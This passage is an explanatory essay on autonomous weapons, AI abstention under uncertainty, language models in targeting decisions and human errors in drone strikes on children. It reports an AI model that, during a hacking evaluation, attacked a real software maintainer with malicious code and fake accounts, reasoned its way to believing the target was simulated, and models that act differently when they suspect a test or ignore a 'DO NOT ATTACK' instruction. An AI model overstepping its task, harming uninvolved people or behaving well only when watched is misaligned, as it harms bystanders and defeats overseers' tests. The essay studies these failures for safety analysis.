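| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% and 4.2% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 10% | 57% | 0.6% and 1.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% and 25.6% |

In most of their wrong answers, the models described something the video did not show, such as a collision. They were about four times as likely to abstain when the question's wording was at fault as when the video lacked the evidence, and a weapon would mainly face missing evidence. All of these models are older than the best models of late 2026.

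The models often had the information they needed to abstain. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple program to distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos using one model's internal numbers, and it did so fairly well. They could also make the model abstain more or less often by adjusting those numbers. So the weakness lies largely in how models use this information when they answer, which is encouraging because designers can change that more easily than they can improve the models' vision.

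Instructing a model to admit doubt is the easiest change to make, and it helped a great deal. It worked less well for Gemma 4 E4B, which is small enough to run on a portable device and so closer to what a drone could carry. Once told that it could decline, Gemma refused a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Training may do better. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) rewarded a model separately for describing a scene accurately and for judging whether the description supported a conclusion. The model then abstained considerably more often on ambiguous pictures, while its accuracy on clear ones hardly changed. The method also worked on Gemma 4 E4B.

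### An ordinary picture of an unusual case

A weapon that was better at holding fire when uncertain would probably have protected the girl while she was only walking and staring, but that protection would weaken as the evidence improved. Once the weapon had intercepted and interpreted her radio message, it could correctly classify her, with 99.5% confidence, as reporting the soldiers' position.

The girl's picture might not trigger any of the detectors described above either, because children, goats and mountains are all common in photographs. A tank under a new type of camouflage net might trigger all of them, although most commanders would find it easy to decide to attack it. The detectors respond to unusual appearance, but the girl's case was unusual because her age mattered morally and she was doing a task that adults normally do.

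A detector that worked on written descriptions might do better, since "a six-year-old reports troop positions by radio" is a rare sentence. But other software would first have to produce that description, including her age and what she was doing.

The designer could also make the threshold depend on her age. If the penalty for wrongly killing a child were 9,999 instead of 99, the weapon would need to be 99.99% sure before firing. This could work if the software recognised her as a child and p meant the probability that killing her is right, not the probability that she is a scout. But the designer would have to think of children beforehand, which abstention was supposed to make unnecessary. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The girl's case gives that objection some force, because a well-calibrated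 system could follow its rules and still not hold fire.

### A system that can only say no

If designers have to name the cases that matter, they can at least use that list only to stop attacks. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which can only stop an attack that people have ordered. It does so if it unexpectedly finds something on a short, fixed list of protected things. One of their examples is a guided bomb falling towards a railway bridge as a passenger train arrives.

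They contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would work out everything that is ethically permitted or required, and they regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at it. Software can make many mistakes when weighing military advantage against civilian deaths. A veto avoids most of that reasoning, and a mistaken veto does not itself kill anyone, though it may let an enemy attack later.

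The list covers only what the law already protects, so the girl is not on it. An army could add children to the list, but if the veto software learned to recognise them from the same pictures as the targeting software, both would tend to miss the same children.

One objection is that enemies will fake the protected signs. Galliott and Scholz answer that faking a red cross is a crime, and that an army can check a suspicious emblem with the Red Cross. They add that the veto applies only to protected objects nobody expected, so planners who already knew about a fake hospital could still attack it. This reply works for a building that planners have days to investigate, but it is much weaker for a person who raises their hands for ten seconds.

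A subtler trick is to paint a sign so that software misreads it but people notice nothing. Galliott and Scholz describe one experiment in which altered stop signs fooled a classifier every time, and another in which software that first located the sign in the scene read every one correctly. They want developers to share the code and pictures openly so that others can find weaknesses, though an enemy could use the same material to practise fooling the software.

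A weapon can also refuse too often. Musandu (2014) argues that Arkin's governor could become a "choke" that blocks many legitimate attacks and leaves the weapon useless to an army. He offers no measurements, but research on abstention gives his worry some support. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a study of questions about pictures in which a simple confidence threshold kept the error rate low only by leaving nearly all the questions unanswered. Devitt and colleagues think mistaken vetoes should be infrequent, but they give no rate either.

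A commander whose weapon keeps holding fire will want to lower the threshold or switch the veto off. By the formula, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 means treating a wrongful attack as 9 times as bad as a missed target instead of 99 times, although it looks like a small technical adjustment. Armies could require a senior officer to approve such a change and record the reason, so that nobody makes it casually in the field.

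Referring doubtful cases to an operator would reduce lost targets, but only while the weapon can contact one. Jamming is common in war, and one of the main attractions of autonomy is that a weapon can keep working without a radio link. Lecture slides by Sobotta, which cite a UN report, describe Kargu-2 drones in Libya that were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It is unclear whether those drones killed anyone without human control.

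With the earlier figures, a weapon that reports 0.995 when the true figure is 0.8 would refer the decision to a person, because it needs 0.997 to fire while someone is available. Once the enemy jams the link, the threshold drops to 0.99 and the weapon fires. The army could prevent this mistake by programming the weapon to hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then anyone with a jammer could stop it from attacking.

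## How language models choose in targeting decisions

If a weapon's software included a large language model, its designers might not have to think of children in advance. Such a model learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, including law books, war memoirs and arguments about child soldiers. Given a written account of Scharre's hillside, a current model can explain that the girl is too young to understand what she is doing and that the soldiers could search her or leave. No programmer has to write a rule about five-year-olds, which weakens the argument that nobody can reduce judgement to rules.

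But a good answer about this particular girl proves little. Scharre's story is well known, so a model may have learned from texts that retell it and draw the moral. A model in a weapon would also be carrying out a task, rather than answering a question about whether killing children is wrong. It would receive orders, a description of the scene and a request for the next action. Only experiments can show whether its choices would match its answers.

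### Ninety simulated crises

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models choose actions in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model played all six invented nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

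Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five targets were military, such as an airbase, and five were dual-use (used by both civilians and armed forces), such as a bridge or a power station. The other five were purely civilian and included a hospital and a refugee camp. Each dual-use or civilian target had a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks. Striking a bridge counted as 5 civilian casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

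Drinkall used four measures:

- Civilian target rate: the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation.
- Dual-use target rate: the same average for dual-use targets.
- Mean casualty value: the average casualty figure across all dual-use and civilian strikes.
- Maximum casualty value: the highest casualty figure in each simulation, averaged over the simulations.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
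|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The percentages are shares of simulations with any civilian strikes, not shares of strikes. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions per simulation, so even Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was little more than 1% of the possible total. But the strikes were clustered. Dividing each model's average by its share of simulations with any civilian strikes gives roughly five per affected simulation for every model. One such strike may have made others more likely, for instance by provoking retaliation.

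Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Each target's casualty value was fixed, so the models chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on. Llama had a higher maximum casualty value than GPT-4o. Some of the other differences between models, including the gap in civilian strikes between GPT-4o and Gemini, could be due to chance.

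Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. That hardly excuses attacking a refugee camp, since every nation could have chosen an airbase or a diplomatic message instead. The study did not compare the models with people, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested. Above all, the models only planned strikes on places and never had to recognise a person or decide whether to spare one.

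### Newer tests of legal judgement

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It excluded scenarios that the models seemed to have memorised in training. Military lawyers wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used them to mark the answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92% of the places where a legal limit applied. GPT-5.4 Pro complied in 88.5%, and three large open models in between 76% and 82%. Claude and GPT also helped mark the responses, which may have raised their scores. All nine models tested did worse at tactics in insurgencies than in wars between states. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to fighters without uniforms, who may include armed children, but they do not report separate results for children.

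Models that mentioned the relevant legal limits more often also broke them less often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a limit, not from ignoring one. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, because more capable models would probably both mention the limits more often and break them less often.

A higher refusal rate did not reliably indicate better judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude 8%, yet Claude complied more often when it answered. The closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of 21 models on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, also found large differences between models.

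### An assistant that looks up the rules

If models break rules mostly because they overlook them, a designer can have the software look up the rules first. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a 2025 white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical assistant that does this.

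In the scenario, a river divides a city, and a reconnaissance vehicle watches from high ground. An enemy armoured vehicle leaves a demilitarised zone and stops near a school. The operator asks in a chat window whether it is now a valid target. The assistant consults the unit's procedures and says no because of the school. (The law alone might allow a proportionate attack.) The assistant then detects movement around the enemy vehicle, cannot identify the source from that distance, and recommends sending a drone. The drone detects wounded soldiers. The assistant advises that there is no valid target and that the operator must not endanger children or wounded people.

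Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB describe the screens and suggest how engineers could build the system, but they report no trial of it. One suggestion is a hand-built catalogue that links what sensors might detect, including wounded and adolescent people, to the rules about them. Another is a language model that retrieves the relevant documents before it answers. Both depend on the drone recognising wounded soldiers, which is hard even in staged tests.

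The operator makes the final decision in this design, so the assistant only has to give good advice, whereas an autonomous weapon would also have to act on that advice.

### Stated judgement and action

The best evidence on whether models act on their own stated judgements began with an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI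 cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise, so an honest mistake was one possible explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested it by recreating the moment before the attack, this time without any real internet access:

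1. They took the summary of earlier work from which the model was continuing its task.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.
3. In some runs they let the model carry on with the task. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

About four additions telling Mythos 5 that its target was real were enough to make it usually answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run.

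Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. They considered real harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that its target was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the belief that the maintainer was simulated, a belief that made it acceptable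 to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A targeting model with the same tendency might take a child's confident walk as evidence that she was a short adult.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

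The improvement in Anthropic's models may be smaller than it looks. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. The later models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models would behave better in general or only when they suspect a test.

These findings concern software, and the researchers do not claim that they apply elsewhere. A model might be more careful with a rifle than with a code repository. But the situation partly resembles the girl's, because an uninvolved person's interests stood in the way of the model's task. An army could ask a model a thousand times whether to shoot a child scout, get a good answer every time, and still know little about what the model would do under orders to stop scouts.

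If a model judges better when asked separately, a fresh copy could serve as a safeguard by answering one question before each strike, such as whether the attack would wrong the person, and blocking the attack if the answer was yes. The copy would need the original evidence, not the first model's account of it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor can accept an attack because the attacking model's reasoning makes it look justified.

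### What changes a model's choice

Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for useful answers and completed tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewards for completing tasks contributed to the attacks, and that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult jobs. Their evidence is indirect because they did not have the training details. Armies can also add their own training. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning.

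An explicit instruction not to attack helps, but it doesn't always prevent an attack. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in three. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The prohibition was in a summary of past work, and a direct order from an operator might be more effective. A separate program that blocks the trigger, like Arkin's governor, would not depend on the model following instructions.

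Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low levels of five factors: chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half of the trials, the question began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

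That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims had the greatest influence on 12 once it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

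Starting a war is a very different decision from shooting one person, but the experiment shows how a safety test could mislead an army. If the test's purpose is obvious, a weapon might pass it and then give different weight to a child's life on patrol.

A model's estimate of whether a scene is real could matter for the same reason. In 89% of the simulated hacking runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fake. It was right, which makes it hard to know how it would act in a real case. A weapon's model would probably learn mostly from simulated battles, so a belief that no real people are present would usually be correct until the first real mission. Telling the model that people are real may not solve this, since that information changed little about what Mythos 5 did.

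### Which models fit on a drone

A model's size largely determines where it can run. Its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally take up two bytes of memory each. A model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes, while the largest open Qwen model in WARBENCH, with 397 billion, needs nearly 800. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the small model needs 2 gigabytes and the large one still needs about 200.

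The small model could fit on a drone's computer. The large one needs a server, perhaps in a command vehicle, and the strongest commercial models run in data centres. A drone could use them only through a radio or satellite link.

Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory:

| Model | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit | Average time per decision, 16-bit and 4-bit |
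|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31 and 20 seconds |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 29 and 18 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 27 and 17 seconds |

In some answers, the small models authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. Shrinking the models made them somewhat faster but much less lawful. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 340 metres in 17 seconds, so one flying straight at the girl would have to start deciding while she was only about a dozen pixels tall in its camera image. A drone that can circle has more time. The laptop's graphics chip also draws about 150 watts, more than a small drone's computer usually gets.

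Models small enough to run on a drone may be more capable than these results suggest. The models tested had to plan whole engagements from long written descriptions, and none had special training in the law of war. A small model trained only to recognise reasons for holding fire might do much better, and models of this size are improving quickly. Li and colleagues also found that violations were less likely when models reasoned at length before answering, but a drone may not have time for this.

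A communications link would let a drone use a better, remote model, but it would usually also let the drone refer the decision to a person. The case for leaving the decision to the remote model is strongest when one operator supervises hundreds of drones or when a reply must come within seconds. If the enemy jams the link, the drone has only the small model it carries.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

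In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its stated reason for refusing the weapons use was reliability. Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion article for a Canadian think tank, that the company would not agree to this use until its models could ensure that such weapons did not mistakenly fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

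The refusal did not cover all military work. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran. People presumably still approved the attacks.

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for removing "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and listed "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, among its uses. On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from doing business with military contractors. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

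The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's position created unacceptable uncertainty for its operations, according to Mills (2026), in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*. Anthropic sued in March. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "illegal and baseless" and violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

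A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September and upheld the designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering what to do next. The Pentagon won by arguing that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog.

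The Pentagon is right that commanders need to know before a mission what their software will do, but a supplier's restrictions are only one source of uncertainty. In the AISI experiments, Anthropic's model sometimes ignored a plain instruction not to attack. Those results came months after the company's refusal and support its stated reason for refusing, whatever the merits of the legal case.

Language models can still be used in weapons after one company refuses to allow it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. Its national security chief argued that the deal was safe because OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, while autonomous weapons need a model on board. Running only in the cloud would prevent the models from controlling a drone that has lost its link, but it would not by itself stop a model in a data centre from choosing a target and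 sending it to a connected drone with no person in between.

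## How well soldiers and drone crews judge the same cases

Having a person review the software's choice of target protects a child only if that person judges better than the software. Armies rarely release enough information about an attack for outsiders to check how well the people involved judged. The best-documented case is an American air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the military's record of what the drone crew said during the operation, and the report of an army general's investigation runs to about 2,000 pages.

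### How children became "adolescents" in Uruzgan

Before dawn, a dozen US special forces soldiers and about 30 Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod to search for a suspected bomb factory. Intercepted calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, a gunship crew spotted vehicles heading towards the troops, and a Predator drone soon took over tracking the vehicles. A crew in Nevada flew the drone while analysts in Florida studied its video.

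The vehicles, eventually three of them, were carrying about 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students and families visiting relatives. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, points out that the air controller with the ground team called the vehicles "bad" as soon as he heard about them, and said the team would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Holder argues that everyone then concentrated on meeting the conditions for a strike, and nobody seriously asked who the passengers were.

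Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, gives the sequence up to the attack:

1. At about 05:37 the analysts reported one child near a vehicle, and then two. The Predator crew doubted it. The pilot complained that the analysts had not said "possible", and told the controller that there were two "possible children".
2. At 06:17 the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer. The crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban.
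3. By about 07:10 the vehicles had turned west. The lead analyst wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be flanking the soldiers. The crew did not pass this on.
4. At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The drone's camera operator suggested about twelve years old, the analysts agreed on "adolescents", and the controller remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

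About an hour later, two helicopter crews arrived to attack. According to Type Investigations (2013), the pilot told them to expect about 21 military-age males and three rifles, and did not mention children. The helicopters fired missiles and rockets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that the crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which indicated women and children.

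The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead. Village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Twelve others were wounded. The troops who searched the wreckage found no weapons.

The analysts had noticed children three hours before the attack, but the information changed as people passed it along, so the main problem was not a failure to see them. Both the crew and the lead analyst changed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* reports that the lead analyst replaced "children" with "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13. An officer who heard "adolescents" would be unlikely to think of a seven-year-old.

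The three rifles were also a mistake. Earlier, when the crew could not find any weapons, the pilot had decided that the men were hiding them under their clothes. But failing to find something should make its presence less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that a group is armed, and that after an hour the camera would have shown a weapon on 60% of armed groups. Seeing none lowers the chance to about 29%:

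(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A simple program that counted children and sent the count to every crew could have made this correction, and would have told the helicopter crews what the analysts had seen. It would not have changed the controller's opinion of armed twelve-year-olds, which others shared. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that everyone involved treated all adult men, and even teenagers old enough to fight, as legitimate targets. He concluded that the strike was within the rules of engagement, although it went against the intent of an order meant to reduce civilian deaths.

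### Kabul and Somalia

On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing to bomb the airport. A suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American troops there three days earlier. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were probably containers of water. The crew's missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, as he parked at home.

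The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He attributed the mistake partly to poor communication and partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

A strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows more clearly how much time matters. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a rushed operation in which the Americans argued about how many people were in a vehicle, mistook a woman for a man and missed a four-year-old child. The Intercept's *Advocates Demand Compensation for U.S. Drone Strike Victims in Somalia* (2023) names the woman as Luul Dahir Mohamed and the child as Mariam Shilow Muse. Both survived the first missile, but a second killed them, according to The Nation's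 *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*. The US command for Africa admitted the deaths a year later, weeks after insisting that its air strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians (PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike*, 2019).

More experienced analysts replayed the same video after the strike and found the woman and the child, and the military's investigators did not blame the video's quality. The investigating officer thought time was the biggest factor, because the original team had felt pressure to report quickly. Some members of that team had never worked with such video before. A computer can examine every frame within seconds, so it might provide some of the benefit of a slow review during the operation, if it could distinguish women from men in video taken from above.

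Investigators found that all three strikes had complied with the applicable rules, but the children were still killed, as in Scharre's example of a machine that follows the rules.

Closer observers also make mistakes. In 2011, helicopter crews in Afghanistan killed nine boys aged 9 to 15. Democracy Now! quotes the only survivor, an eleven-year-old, who said the helicopters hovered over the boys and scanned them before opening fire. The following year, in Kapisa province, a ground commander called in an air strike on eight "adult-sized" males who seemed to be carrying weapons. Type Investigations cites press reports that they were children. The coalition's general accepted that eight "young Afghans" had died but said his forces had followed every directive precisely. The coalition later called the claims of civilian deaths unfounded.

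Nobody can work out an error rate from these strikes. Investigators examined most of them because they had gone wrong, and armies do not publish similar files on vehicles that a crew watched for hours and then left alone.

### Restraint and its price

Soldiers sometimes hold fire on children, as the Rangers did with the girl on the mountain, and some have suffered for it. On 25 August 2000 the West Side Boys, a Sierra Leonean militia made up largely of children, surrounded a patrol of the Royal Irish Regiment and captured eleven British soldiers and a Sierra Leonean officer. P. W. Singer, who has written a book on child soldiers, says the patrol's commander had been unwilling to fire on children with rifles.

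The militia released five of the soldiers within days. On 10 September, British special forces and paratroopers attacked the camp and freed the rest. One British soldier and at least 25 militia members died, and some estimates of the militia's deaths are much higher. Nobody seems to have established how many of the dead were under 18. If Singer is right, sparing the children on the road led to an assault in which soldiers had much less opportunity to avoid killing people.

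It is uncertain how much the commander's reluctance contributed to the capture. His patrol had left its planned route, for which the army later criticised him, and was badly outnumbered. Opening fire might have got them all killed.

An army that loses a drone does not have to send paratroopers to rescue it, so holding fire carries less risk for a machine than for a patrol. Remotely piloted drones share this advantage, so it is not an argument for letting software decide whether to fire.

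### Heller and Arkin on human weakness

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller thinks that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts on their conclusions. Heller argues that decades of psychological research show that people are nothing like this, especially in combat.

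He also thinks that critics exaggerate how much understanding the law of war requires. Because the legal test is how a person acts, a weapon can apply it by recognising a uniform or raised hands, without knowing what anyone intends. Detecting a fake surrender does require insight into intentions, but if soldiers were good at it, fighters would have stopped faking surrender long ago.

Heller then discusses Human Rights Watch's example of the mother whose children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, he expects software to recognise them at least as well as a soldier would. If they look real but the mother shouts at the children to stop playing, software may understand her when a foreign soldier does not. He concedes that if she shouts nothing that clear, a soldier would be better at recognising that she fears a misunderstanding and that the children are playing.

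But a soldier who can understand the scene may still fail to. Heller imagines a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and is terrified of being killed. The recruit has to read the mother's face correctly, recognise the game, conclude that nobody is attacking, and lower the rifle before firing in self-defence.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, had already argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. A machine need not shoot first to protect itself, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, a correlation that fits his claim but doesn't prove it.

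Arkin also hoped machines would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. The standard example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Members of its crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

The Uruzgan transcript supports Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment better than his point about fear. The Predator crew were safe in Nevada and sounded eager rather than frightened. Removing fear and anger from a system also does not guarantee that it will weigh evidence fairly. In the AISI experiments, Claude Mythos 5 found bad reasons to believe that the person it was attacking was simulated. A machine in place of the Uruzgan helicopters would have stopped firing only if its designers had trained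 it to look for women and children, or had at least thought to treat bright clothing as a warning.

Heller's own comparison is also uneven, because it sets an exhausted, frightened soldier against a machine that engineers have yet to build. The figures he cites come from easier tasks. One system sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78% accuracy, and another recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure is much evidence of how well a system would classify a person who is a few pixels tall in the image.

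### A Ranger who shot at the wrong position

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, knows from experience how badly soldiers can judge, but he still wants a person to decide. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

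Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them, but he objects to letting them decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks that soldiers judge such a scene from its context, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He does not expect more data to close the gap.

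His own story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines. All his sources agreed and he was still wrong, although a machine that received the same reports might have fired too. The crew in Uruzgan also had plenty of context, and they used it to interpret a morning prayer as preparation for an attack.

What Ramos did next suggests a better argument for having a human decide. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Someone who has to answer for a shot has a reason to take care over it, and the people harmed have someone to hold to account. This argument holds even if soldiers are no more accurate than machines. It is weaker when the responsible person has been given a misleading summary, as the ground commander in Uruzgan had.

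### What a fair comparison would need

No published study seems to have tested soldiers or drone crews and targeting software on the same cases. Heller sees no obvious way to compare how well people and machines recognise fake surrenders. In the closest tests, people and vision models identified objects in distorted pictures or answered questions about strange pictures, without having to decide whether to attack.

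A proper study could use recorded drone footage of people whose identity investigators later established. It would need to include vehicles that crews rightly left alone as well as strikes that went wrong. Unless soldiers and drone crews judge the same cases, even large differences between them are hard to interpret. Gregory mentions a study of Afghan data from 2010–11 which found that drones were ten times as likely as conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. People controlled both, so the gap might come from the missions that commanders gave to drones, or from how drone crews worked.

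The soldiers and the software should also have the same information, including any radio intercepts. An army deciding which to deploy may reasonably want to compare a whole patrol, which can listen and search people, with a drone that has one camera. But if the patrol did better, that would not show that soldiers have better judgement.

Officers and software also need the same amount of time to judge each case. The Somalia case suggests that people can misjudge a video in minutes and judge the same video correctly after careful review. A test that gave officers an afternoon and the software two seconds would mostly measure the effect of the extra time.

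Stress is harder to reproduce, because researchers can't ethically make volunteers believe that they are about to be killed. Rested volunteers in an office, who know that nobody will die, are close to the idealised soldier Heller complains about. Software that gets clean, well-lit footage has a similar advantage over the same software in a dusty valley. Researchers could reduce both advantages by tiring the volunteers and degrading the footage.

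The results should keep ordinary and unusual cases apart. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 are unusual, and that the error rates are as follows (all of these figures are invented):

| | Soldiers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 990 ordinary cases | 5%, or about 50 | 2%, or about 20 |
| Errors in 10 unusual cases | 20%, or 2 | 70%, or 7 |
| All errors | about 52 | about 27 |

The software makes about half as many errors as the soldiers overall, but more than three times as many in the unusual cases. If an enemy notices this and raises the number of unusual cases to 100, the soldiers make 65 errors and the software makes 88. At these error rates, the software makes fewer errors in total only if fewer than about 6% of cases are unusual.

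Each of those counts should also separate people wrongly attacked from people wrongly spared. Otherwise, a system that attacks too rarely could get the same score as one that attacks too often.

### One mistake in many copies

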